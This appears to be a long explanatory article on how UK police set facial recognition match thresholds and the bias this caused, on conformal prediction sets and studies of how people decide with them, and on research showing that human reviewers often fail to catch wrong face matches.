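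The higher threshold did not last long, but accounts of the dates differ. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a 2026 report by HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. Wilding and Boffey say that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the reversal came the month after the council's order. Both accounts can be right if the council gave the order in October.

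The forces argued that the change had made the searches much less useful. According to the council's documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". One complaint was that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. Biometric Update reports that false positives and successful matches both fell, so police lost some correct leads.

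The figures of 56 and 14 per cent count every potential match, right or wrong, so it is unclear how many correct matches the police lost. In the example of 1,000 searches, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 cuts the number of non-empty lists from 393 to 92, a fall of about three quarters, similar to the fall from 56 to 14 per cent. Only about eight of the 301 lists that disappear contained the right person. With poor crime-scene images, the proportion could be much higher. Police would need to know how many of the lost matches had led to the right suspect. They may not have had this information, since the inspectors found that forces often lacked the data to evaluate how much the searches contributed to investigations.

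The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that at the police setting, the software returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99 per cent only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

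The main defence of a low threshold is that police must check each potential match twice and look for other evidence before they act on it, so the software itself makes no decisions. If reviewers reject nearly all the wrong candidates, a low threshold mainly takes up their time. The laboratory did not test whether reviewers do this, and the 99.8 per cent success rate it found at a threshold of 0.70 is for the software alone.

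Critics doubt that this protection is enough. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police resources. Preston, Lowe and colleagues, writing on behalf of the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee forces, concluded in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

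The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before. By then police chiefs had known for more than a year. The regulator had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police throughout, and said it was disappointing that they had not told it sooner.

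There is little evidence of how much harm the lower threshold has done. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, but they found weaknesses in the checks the Home Office relies on. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants police to stop using the software at its current settings.

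The two sides are weighing different losses. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, while a false one can bring an innocent person under suspicion. The losses in the earlier formula for document searches apply here too, but they fall on different people. A police force that sets its own threshold is directly affected when it loses leads, and has less reason to notice the people on its lists whom it never contacts.

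### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers' photographs, and the algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches.

Its scores also completely separated searches for people in the database from searches for people who were not. The right candidate scored between 3,981 and 18,922 when present, while the highest-scoring stranger in searches for absent people scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold between these ranges, such as 3,500, therefore returned every right person and no strangers, for all the groups in the test.

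Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold out of this gap. At a threshold of 2,010, searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody 5 per cent of the time overall, 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women. The overall differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant here, but those by age were. At 7,727, well above the gap, the algorithm found 95 per cent of the people in the database, but only 90.2 per cent of Black women compared with 95.3 per cent of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

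The new algorithm is clearly better than the old one on these photographs. To avoid all wrong lists, the old one had to miss 8 per cent of the people in the database, while the new one missed nobody. But the result does not show that a threshold of 3,500 will work as well in police use. Poor photographs may lower the scores of the right people, and a larger database may raise the score of the closest stranger. Together, these changes could close the gap between the right people's scores and the stranger's.

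The gap also did not hold for a pair of identical twins among the volunteers, whose pictures scored about as high against each other as two pictures of one person. Neither algorithm mistook one twin for the other when both were in the database. The laboratory excluded comparisons between the twins from the searches for absent people, where a threshold of 3,500 might well have returned the wrong twin.

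Without a threshold, the new algorithm still returns a full list of strangers whenever the person searched for is not in the database, so the choice of setting remains as important as the choice of software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that the police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy".

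## Can the size of the list show how unsure the system is?

If a diagnostic system always returns five diseases, a doctor cannot tell from the length of the list whether the first has a probability of 97 per cent or 25 per cent. Designers can instead let the length vary, so that cases that are harder for the system get longer lists. A prediction set is a list of this type that contains the right answer at a stated rate, called its coverage.

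In a face search, police choose the threshold first and learn from tests how many people it misses. In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and two co-authors set out in 2005, the designer first chooses the coverage, then uses cases with known answers to set the threshold.

### From nine known cases to a rule

Suppose that a model sorts photographs of rashes into eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, and gives each disease a probability. The developers want the lists to contain the right disease 80 per cent of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual procedure. With invented numbers, it goes as follows:

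1. The developers set aside some photographs that they did not use for training and whose right answers they know. These are the calibration cases, and here there are nine.
2. They give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right disease. If a photograph shows psoriasis and the model gave psoriasis 0.95, the score is 0.05. A high score means that the model did badly. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
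3. They add one to the number of cases, multiply by the coverage and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.80 = 8, so the eighth score, 0.60, becomes the limit. Statisticians call this limit a quantile.
4. For a new photograph, the software lists every disease whose score would be 0.60 or less if it were the right one. In other words, it lists every disease with a probability of 0.40 or more.

The new photograph's score can fall in ten places relative to the nine known scores: below the lowest, in one of the eight gaps, or above the highest. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, all ten are equally likely. In eight of them, the new score is no higher than 0.60 and the right disease is on the list, so the rule gives 80 per cent coverage.

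Here are the lists for three new photographs, with the calculation repeated for 90 per cent coverage. The limit is then the ninth score, 0.90, so the software lists every disease with a probability of 0.10 or more.

| Photograph | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List at 80% coverage | List at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Eczema | Eczema |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | Eczema, psoriasis | Eczema, psoriasis |
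| C | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | None | All three |

The model is least certain about photograph C, yet at 80 per cent coverage C has the shortest list. A reviewer who has learned that short lists mean easy cases would take C for an easy one. To deal with empty lists, some designers always include the most probable label (an answer the model can give), and others let the reviewer choose from all the labels. Some scores add up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the right label, which makes the length of the list follow the difficulty of the case more closely.

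Nine cases are too few for some levels of coverage. For 95 per cent, the third step gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores. The software would therefore have to list all three diseases every time.

### What 80 per cent coverage means

The guarantee applies on average over many cases, and only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the developers calibrate with sharp photographs taken by nurses, but patients then send in blurred ones from their phones, coverage may fall below 80 per cent. The right answer must also be one of the labels. If a rash has a fourth cause, that cause will never be on the list, just as a face search cannot return a person who is not in the database.

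The true coverage also depends on which cases happen to be chosen for calibration. With only nine cases, it could easily be 70 or 90 per cent. According to Hullman and colleagues, the typical deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so using 900 cases instead of nine would reduce it to about a tenth.

Coverage is how often a method's lists contain the right answer over many uses, not the chance that a particular list is right. For photograph B, the model gives eczema and psoriasis a combined probability of 92 per cent, while the empty list for photograph C has no chance of being right. Hullman and colleagues found that some researchers wrongly describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and compare this to a common mistake about 95 per cent confidence intervals, which also describe how a method performs over many uses.

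The lists can also reach the promised average while missing the right disease much more often in one group of patients than in another. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients belong to a group whose lists contain the right disease 90 per cent of the time, and the other 200 belong to a group whose lists contain it 40 per cent of the time. Then 720 + 80 = 800 lists are correct, which is the promised 80 per cent. Developers can calibrate separately for each group if they have enough cases from each, but they cannot guarantee coverage for each individual patient without making assumptions about how the data are distributed.

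### Do people choose better from a list that varies?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that compared lists of fixed and varying length, with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any label, including ones not on the list.

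The researchers calibrated the sets to match the coverage of the top three, and told participants what the coverage was. People with the sets were more accurate than people with the top three on every task:

| Task | Coverage of top three | Coverage of sets | Average length of sets | Advantage of sets over top three (effect size) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
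| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. On the emotions task, people with the sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people with the top three. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

The advantage may have come from the sets being shorter on average, from their length showing how certain the model was, or both. The trial cannot fully separate these explanations, but a follow-up suggests that shortness mattered a great deal. Another 50 people did the emotions task with sets that averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, and their accuracy was only 56.9 per cent. For sets of any given length, people did about equally well in both versions. Accuracy was lower overall in the longer version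 because fewer of its sets contained just one label.

The researchers also withheld the order of the labels, so a participant who saw three labels could not tell which one the model ranked first, even when the model was nearly certain. A ranked top three might have done better, so the trial does not show that a list of varying length beats a ranked list of fixed length.

Cases with longer sets were harder for people as well as for the model. Participants without any help made more mistakes on these cases, so a reviewer could use the length of a set to decide where to spend more time. But a set can help people and still leave them less accurate than the model. On emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time, while people with the sets were right 59.1 per cent of the time. People also did worse than the model on names, but better on objects.

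The three tasks had only 10 or 20 possible labels. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000, which allows much longer lists. In this study, 600 people each labelled 16 images. One group had no help, and the other groups saw either the model's first choice, its top ten or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95 per cent. The sets were in order of probability but, unlike the other two displays, did not include the probabilities. Overall, people were right 41 per cent of the time without help, 63 per cent with the first choice, 64 per cent with the top ten and 66 per cent with the sets.

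The length of the set had a large effect that these averages don't show. On hard images whose sets averaged eight labels, people with the sets were right 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent for people with the top ten, although the margins of error overlap. On hard images whose sets averaged about 51 labels, people with the sets were right only 52.8 per cent of the time. The sets contained the right label for nine out of ten images in both groups, so the longer sets were just as reliable, but people found it harder to pick the right label from them.

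Zhang and colleagues also tested images that they had distorted with blur, frost or snow. The calibration images had no such distortion, so the guarantee did not apply. The sets for hard distorted images nevertheless grew long enough to contain the right label for nine out of ten of those in the test. The table shows how often people labelled these images correctly:

| Average length of the sets | No help | Model's first choice | Top ten | Conformal set |
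|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the images in the first row, the sets were clearly the most useful display. For those in the second, people did no better with a list of about 91 labels than with no list. The top ten, which contained the right label for only two images in ten, seems to have misled them. On easy distorted images, people did worst with the sets of the three displays, at 79.5 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent with the first choice alone. The model's first choice was right for all of these images, so extra labels could only distract people.

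A very long list shows that the system is unsure, but a short warning could convey the same thing, and no one would have to read 91 labels.

### What the length leaves out

A reviewer who sees "eczema, psoriasis" in alphabetical order doesn't know which is more probable. Hullman and colleagues assess such information by asking what a perfectly rational user could do with it. This user knows from long experience how often each disease is right for each possible list, and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The value of the list is then

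expected loss without the list − expected loss with the list

No real user can do better than this with the same information.

In an invented example, 200 patients each get a list containing eczema and psoriasis. For 100 of them, the model gives eczema a probability of 0.55 and psoriasis 0.40. For the other 100, it gives eczema 0.42 and psoriasis 0.53. If these probabilities are accurate, eczema is right for 97 of the 200 patients and psoriasis for 93. A rational user who sees only an unordered set picks eczema every time and is right 97 times. If the list puts the more probable disease first, she picks it and is right 55 + 53 = 108 times.

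The order therefore adds 11 correct diagnoses here. The probabilities themselves become useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may act on a possible melanoma even if psoriasis is more likely, so she has to know how likely melanoma is.

Accurate probabilities would be the best information for a rational user who has no information beyond the model's. But they are hard to obtain, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of labels. A doctor who has examined the patient has information the model lacks, so she may do worse if she replaces her own judgement with the model's probability.

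People use sets in different ways. Some of Zhang's participants formed an opinion first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow down the options before looking closely. Clinicians interviewed by another research team said they would use a set to rule dangerous conditions in or out. Only a person who forms an opinion before reading the set gives a judgement that the set has not influenced.

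### When the best list leaves out the likeliest answer

The probability ranking principle, which puts the most probable answers first, ignores the chance that a reviewer will confuse one answer with another. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, show that such confusion can make a conformal set a poor choice. Their example has three labels, say eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

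The reviewer has to choose from the list. When a patient has eczema, she picks at random from whatever is on it. She never confuses psoriasis with ringworm, but when a patient has either of these and eczema is also on the list, she wrongly picks eczema 40 per cent of the time. For 100 patients, her correct diagnoses are:

| List | Eczema (40 patients) | Psoriasis (35 patients) | Ringworm (25 patients) | Total correct |
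|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Eczema, psoriasis | 20 | 21 | 0 | 41 |
| All three | 13 | 21 | 15 | 49 |
| Psoriasis, ringworm | 0 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Conformal prediction adds diseases in order of probability, so it can produce only the first three lists or an empty one. The list with the best average accuracy leaves out eczema, the most probable disease, because including it causes so many mistakes. But with this list, all 40 patients with eczema get the wrong diagnosis, which no clinic would accept.

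De Toni and colleagues propose software that builds each list from the model's probabilities and a table of the reviewer's usual confusions. They tested it on noisy photographs with simulated reviewers, whose errors were modelled on real people's. At the highest noise level, the simulated reviewers were right 60.3 per cent of the time alone, 86.0 per cent with the best conformal sets and 87.4 per cent with the new lists. At the lowest noise level, they were right 95.7 per cent of the time with either kind of list. The software had an exact table of the simulated reviewers' confusions, so the small gain over conformal sets might disappear with real people, for whom the table would only be an estimate.

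### Equal coverage, unequal help

Calibrating separately for each group of patients seems fair, because each group's lists then contain the right answer equally often. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes people's decisions fairer. In randomized trials on three tasks, some participants had no help and others saw one of three types of list. The researchers calibrated the first type on all cases together and the second separately for each group, and chose the average length of the third.

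The researchers measured how much the sets improved people's accuracy on each group of cases, compared with no help. If accuracy rose by 12 points for one group and 4 for another, the disparity would be 8 points. The sets helped some groups more than others, and separate calibration increased the disparity.

The likely reason is the length of the lists. Suppose the rash model is less accurate for patients with dark skin because its training data included few of them. If the developers calibrate on all patients together, these patients' lists will contain the right disease less often. Calibrating separately for each group corrects this by making their lists longer and other patients' lists shorter. But doctors choose less accurately from longer lists, so patients with dark skin benefit less from the system even though their coverage is equal.

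Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups lists of equal average length instead. Lists for the harder group will then omit the right answer more often. Participants in these trials could choose any label, so they could still pick the right answer when the list omitted it. If a system forbids answers outside the list, every omission causes an error, and most of these errors affect the group for which the model is already less accurate.

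### Should reviewers have to choose from the list?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, argue that requiring people to choose from the list can improve their decisions. People who can ignore the list need to judge well when to do so, and a designer cannot guarantee that they will. Requiring them to choose from it lets the designer control how often the right answer is ruled out. The researchers compare this restriction to aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

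They tested the idea with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Each photograph had 16 possible labels. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then any label outside the set. If a set was empty, both versions offered all 16 labels. People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the model 84.8 per cent.

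Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage setting that gave competitive results. In the lenient version, people rarely made good use of their freedom to choose a label outside the set. They got fewer cases right when the set lacked the correct label than they got wrong when the set contained it. This comparison overstates the benefit of the restriction because some of those errors were wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version also allows. The strict version's higher accuracy is better evidence of that benefit.

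A simple formula shows when the restriction helps:

strict accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the list contains the right answer

lenient accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the list contains the right answer + (1 − coverage) × share of bad lists that people correct

Suppose a strict system requires people to choose from the list, while a lenient one also lets them give an answer that isn't on it. When the list contains the right answer, people choose it 92 per cent of the time under the strict system and 88 per cent under the lenient one. When the list lacks the right answer, people using the lenient system find it 30 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent coverage, meaning that 95 per cent of lists contain the right answer, the strict system leads to the right answer 87.4 per cent of the time and the lenient one 85.1 per cent. With 80 per cent coverage, the lenient system is more accurate,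 at 76.4 per cent compared with 73.6 per cent. It would also be slightly more accurate at 95 per cent coverage if people found the right answer for 80 per cent of the lists that lack it.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, coverage was low for one group of hard images, where the model's first choice was right only 40 per cent of the time. People who saw that choice and could search for another label were right 55.6 per cent of the time, which would have been impossible if they had been forced to accept the model's choice. When coverage is high, people seldom choose a label outside the list anyway. In the three-task trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants with conformal sets chose a label from the set 92 to 99 per cent of the time, close to the coverage the researchers had told them.

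The evidence for the strict version comes from one task, in which online volunteers looked at the same photographs as the model. A doctor who has evidence the model lacks could correct more of the bad lists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for trials with experts such as doctors. According to Cresswell and colleagues, Straitouri and others have since examined how the restriction can cause harm.

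Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. A doctor who recognises ringworm but can enter only eczema or psoriasis has to record a diagnosis she knows is wrong. She will appear in the records to have agreed with the system, and the developers will not learn from her that the list was faulty.

The restriction matters most when the list has only one label, because the reviewer then has no choice. Zhang and colleagues calculated sets for 25,000 ordinary images, and 56 per cent of the sets contained at most one label. Under a strict rule, the reviewer could only enter the model's answer for each image with a single label.

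## Do people catch wrong face matches when they review the list?

Police defend a low threshold by saying that people check every candidate before anyone acts. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the US Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the White House science office, advises police to use the results of a face search only as an investigative lead, never as the sole basis for identifying someone or for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States. If a search returns several candidates, officers should review the top ones by eye before they focus on one. The Justice Department has since archived the report and warns that it may be outdated, but police in Britain and Detroit work under much the same rule.

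The advice to review several candidates assumes that an officer will notice when the top face, or every face on the list, is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption with passport staff, fingerprint examiners and volunteers.

### How often reviewers choose correctly

The Australian Passport Office compares each applicant's photo with existing passport photos to find people who already hold a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, face recognition software searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar stranger with an older picture of the applicant. Participants saw the eight faces in random order and without scores. They had 18 seconds to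 pick the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners, who specialise in suspected fraud | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport staff who check candidate lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

The passport staff were wrong on about half the lists. Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the staff did, but would have caught no fraud, so the comparison doesn't make the staff's work worthless. The staff had worked at the office for eight years on average, and those with longer service did no better than the rest. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so accuracy depended heavily on who did the checking.

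In a NIST test with police mugshots, the same company's software had put the right person among the first eight candidates in about 90 per cent of searches. White and colleagues conclude that a system that combines such software with human reviewers may be only about half as accurate as the software's test results suggest.

Fraud is rarer in real passport checks than in the test. According to some reports, about one in 400 applications is fraudulent, and staff check about 60 lists a day, so an officer might see one fraud every seven working days. White and colleagues expect people to miss more frauds when they are this rare, because people in other experiments often overlooked mismatched faces that appeared rarely. A police reviewer may spend longer than 18 seconds on a face, which should help, but she usually has a worse picture than a passport photo.

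Officers also make many mistakes when they compare a photo with a person in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared ID photos with the people who presented them and accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else.

### What happens when the software suggests an answer

The passport test hid the ranking, but a police reviewer may see it, along with a score for each face and each candidate's criminal record. Any of these could lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

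Fingerprint examiners also work with ranked lists. They run an unknown print through an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns the most similar prints in its database. Dror and Wertheim studied how these lists affect examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. As part of their normal casework, 23 examiners received 3,680 lists, with 55,200 comparisons in all, and did not know that the researchers had changed the matching print's position. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

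Examiners have good reason to favor the top candidate, since in ordinary casework the true match, if there is one, is usually ranked first. But if the right person is not in the database, the software ranks the most similar stranger first, and examiners favor that stranger for the same reason. Some examiners therefore want the software to hide the scores and shuffle the list. This would have little downside with eight candidates, but with 200, reviewers would have to examine every face with equal care and would lose information that is useful when the right person is in the database.

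Stewart and Kukucka tested how scores and personal details affected the judgments of 149 online volunteers acting as face examiners. Each volunteer compared a surveillance picture of a robber with three candidates and could also answer "none of them". The candidates were lookalikes found through reverse image searches, so all were presumably innocent.

In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Volunteers rated how similar each face looked to the robber's from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the face with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. Higher scores made the faces look more like the robber's, but hardly changed whom the volunteers accused. Thirty-eight picked the candidate with 98, 35 picked the one with 90 and 37 picked the one with 84. Altogether, 110 of the 149 volunteers picked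 an innocent man.

In the other task, the candidates came with random biographical details. One had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Volunteers most often picked the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes. An officer should take into account that a candidate was in prison at the time. But if she reads such details before she compares the faces, a criminal record counts twice, once as a reason for suspicion and again because it makes the face look more familiar. She can avoid this by comparing the faces and writing down her judgement before she reads the details.

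The experiment has weaknesses. The volunteers were not examiners, and only 21 of them made fewer than two mistakes when asked to recall six simple statements about the candidates. All three scores were also high, and the volunteers might have judged a candidate with a score of 40 differently from one with 98.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave some volunteers a verdict on whether two faces matched. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding those who misjudged pictures of celebrities. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of faces, chosen because an algorithm could not easily tell them apart. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried the right label for half of these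 volunteers and the wrong one for the other half.

To analyse the answers, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error count mixes together. The first is how well people can tell true pairs from false ones:

d′ = z(share of true pairs accepted) − z(share of false pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The second is the criterion, which measures how much resemblance people demand before they answer "same".

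| Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label clearly shifted people's criterion, meaning how much difference between two faces they were prepared to overlook. It did not stop them from seeing those differences, as the variation in d′ is within the margin of error. Labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent).

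Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong verdict from the software than reaching a correct one unaided. Their volunteers followed the software's labels even when told to ignore them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, so a reminder to look carefully may not be enough. In that paper's own experiment, people relied on the software more when they were in a hurry.

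Skill with faces doesn't seem to protect people either. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants were given a made-up decision and told it came from a "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional memory for faces. It swayed participants who were good with faces as much as those who were not. A second officer who knows what the first one concluded is in a similar position.

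### The case for review

The seven facial examiners in the passport test give the best evidence that review can work. When the applicant was on the list, they overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else, but they picked a wrong face 20 per cent less often. They also made 25 per cent fewer errors on lists without the applicant. In a police search, rejecting wrong faces is the skill that matters most to the people on the list, because accepting one puts an innocent person under suspicion.

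The test may even have understated examiners' ability, because they had 18 seconds per list and their expertise shows most clearly when they have plenty of time. In their own work, forensic examiners may spend weeks or months on a comparison.

Still, the examiners were wrong on three lists in ten, and there were only seven of them. White and colleagues also cannot tell whether the examiners learned their skill or always had it. They worked beside other specialists and discussed their decisions, which has improved accuracy in other experiments. But they may also have stayed in the job because they were good at it. Some recommended training methods have not improved accuracy in tests. White and colleagues therefore suggest testing staff on realistic lists and giving the work to those who score well, which costs little and does not require knowing why they are good.

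People and software might also correct each other's mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* states that this would require the reviewer to overrule the software when it is wrong and defer to it when she is wrong. She can seldom know which of them is wrong.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, showed people the decisions of a simulated face recognition system. This made them more accurate than they were alone, but never as accurate as the system alone. In one version, the system made mistakes only on pairs of faces that people without its help judged correctly more than 89 per cent of the time. Although these mistakes should have been the easiest to catch, participants often let them stand, and they also overruled many of the system's correct answers.

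Reviewers may miss wrong matches because they see the algorithm's result before they decide. Howard and colleagues describe an alternative in which the examiner decides without knowing that result, and another person combines the two judgements. They cite a comparison of examiners and algorithms by Phillips and colleagues (2018) as proof that this improves accuracy. An agency can easily arrange such a procedure for a single pair of photographs. In a database search, it can hide the scores and the order from the reviewer, but the software still influences her because she sees only the faces it selected. Howard and colleagues also warn that similar features may mislead both people and algorithms. If so, some of the software's errors will be hard for any reviewer to see.

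### Why a second look at the face is weak evidence

If the right person is not in the database, a face search returns lookalikes. A reviewer who then decides that a candidate looks like the man in the footage has only confirmed the resemblance that put the candidate on the list.

The strength of a reviewer's "yes" depends on how much more often she says it to the right person than to a wrong one:

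strength = share of right people accepted ÷ share of wrong people accepted

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of true matches, 5 per cent of random strangers and 40 per cent of lookalikes (these rates are invented). She is then 18 times as likely to say "yes" to a true match as to a random stranger (0.90 ÷ 0.05), but only 2.25 times as likely to say "yes" to a true match as to a lookalike (0.90 ÷ 0.40).

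Her review multiplies the odds that a candidate is the right person by this strength. If 100 of 400 candidates are right and 300 are wrong, the odds before her review are 1 to 3.

| Who the 300 wrong candidates are | Right people accepted | Wrong people accepted | Accepted candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strangers | 90 | 15 | 86% |
| Lookalikes | 90 | 120 | 43% |

The reviewer is equally careful in both rows, but her "yes" is less reliable in the second because the wrong candidates are harder to reject. In that row, a person she accepts is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If she has only tested herself on random strangers, she will greatly overestimate how reliable she is.

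The reviewer's "no" is more useful than her "yes". She rejects 60 per cent of lookalikes and only 10 per cent of right people, so a rejection is six times as likely for a lookalike and counts in the candidate's favour. She clears 180 of the 300 lookalikes, which makes this kind of review worth doing as a way to shorten the list.

British police have a second officer repeat the comparison. If she has the same error rates as the first officer and her mistakes are independent of his, she accepts 81 of the 90 right people and 48 of the 120 lookalikes he passed on, and 63 per cent of those who remain are right. But she sees only the lookalikes who fooled him, and they may fool her too. If she accepts 95 per cent of everybody he passed on, right or wrong, the figure stays at 43 per cent, and her confirmation adds no evidence even though the file now records two.

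Corroboration, meaning evidence independent of both the search and the likeness it found, can improve accuracy far more than a second look at the face. Suppose that phone or work records place 80 per cent of the right people near the scene, but only 2 per cent of the lookalikes, many of whom live far away. Of the candidates the first reviewer accepted, 72 right people and two or three lookalikes would pass this check, so about 97 per cent of the remaining candidates would be right.

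A longer list makes the reviewer's task harder. If each stranger had only a 5 per cent chance of looking like a match to the reviewer, independently of the others, a list of eight strangers would include at least one such face 34 per cent of the time, and a list of 50 would include one 92 per cent of the time.

A strength of 2.25 may be realistic, although people did better in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Without a label, they accepted 70 per cent of true pairs and 19 per cent of false ones, a strength of 3.7. Those who saw the label "same person" reached only 2.9, and their position is closer to that of a reviewer who knows that the software has proposed a candidate. The false pairs were difficult, but the researchers did not pick them from a database of millions.

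White and colleagues found signs that large databases produce closer lookalikes. In earlier research, people who chose from ten faces selected by other people were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The higher error rate in the passport test is partly due to ageing, since the two photos of each applicant were taken years apart. But participants also did badly on lists without the applicant, where ageing cannot be the reason. White and colleagues attribute this to the software, which could search over a million images for the faces most likely to confuse people.

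Participants were also slightly less accurate with white applicants than with others (48.1 per cent compared with 52.3). White and colleagues suggest this may be because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more possible lookalikes for white applicants.

The argument is weaker when the photographs are sharp enough to show moles and small scars, which barely affect the software's score. If an examiner finds the same scar in the same place in both pictures, that is new evidence and may be strong.

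### Line-ups built around a candidate

A witness, like a second officer, may not provide independent evidence that a match is right. Police often put the candidate's photo in a line-up with pictures of other people, called fillers, and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to this practice in a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Florida. Even an innocent candidate resembles the culprit, because the face search software selected him for that resemblance. Police choose the fillers to resemble the candidate, and nobody has compared them with the culprit. The candidate is therefore likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory, even if the witness remembers the culprit well.

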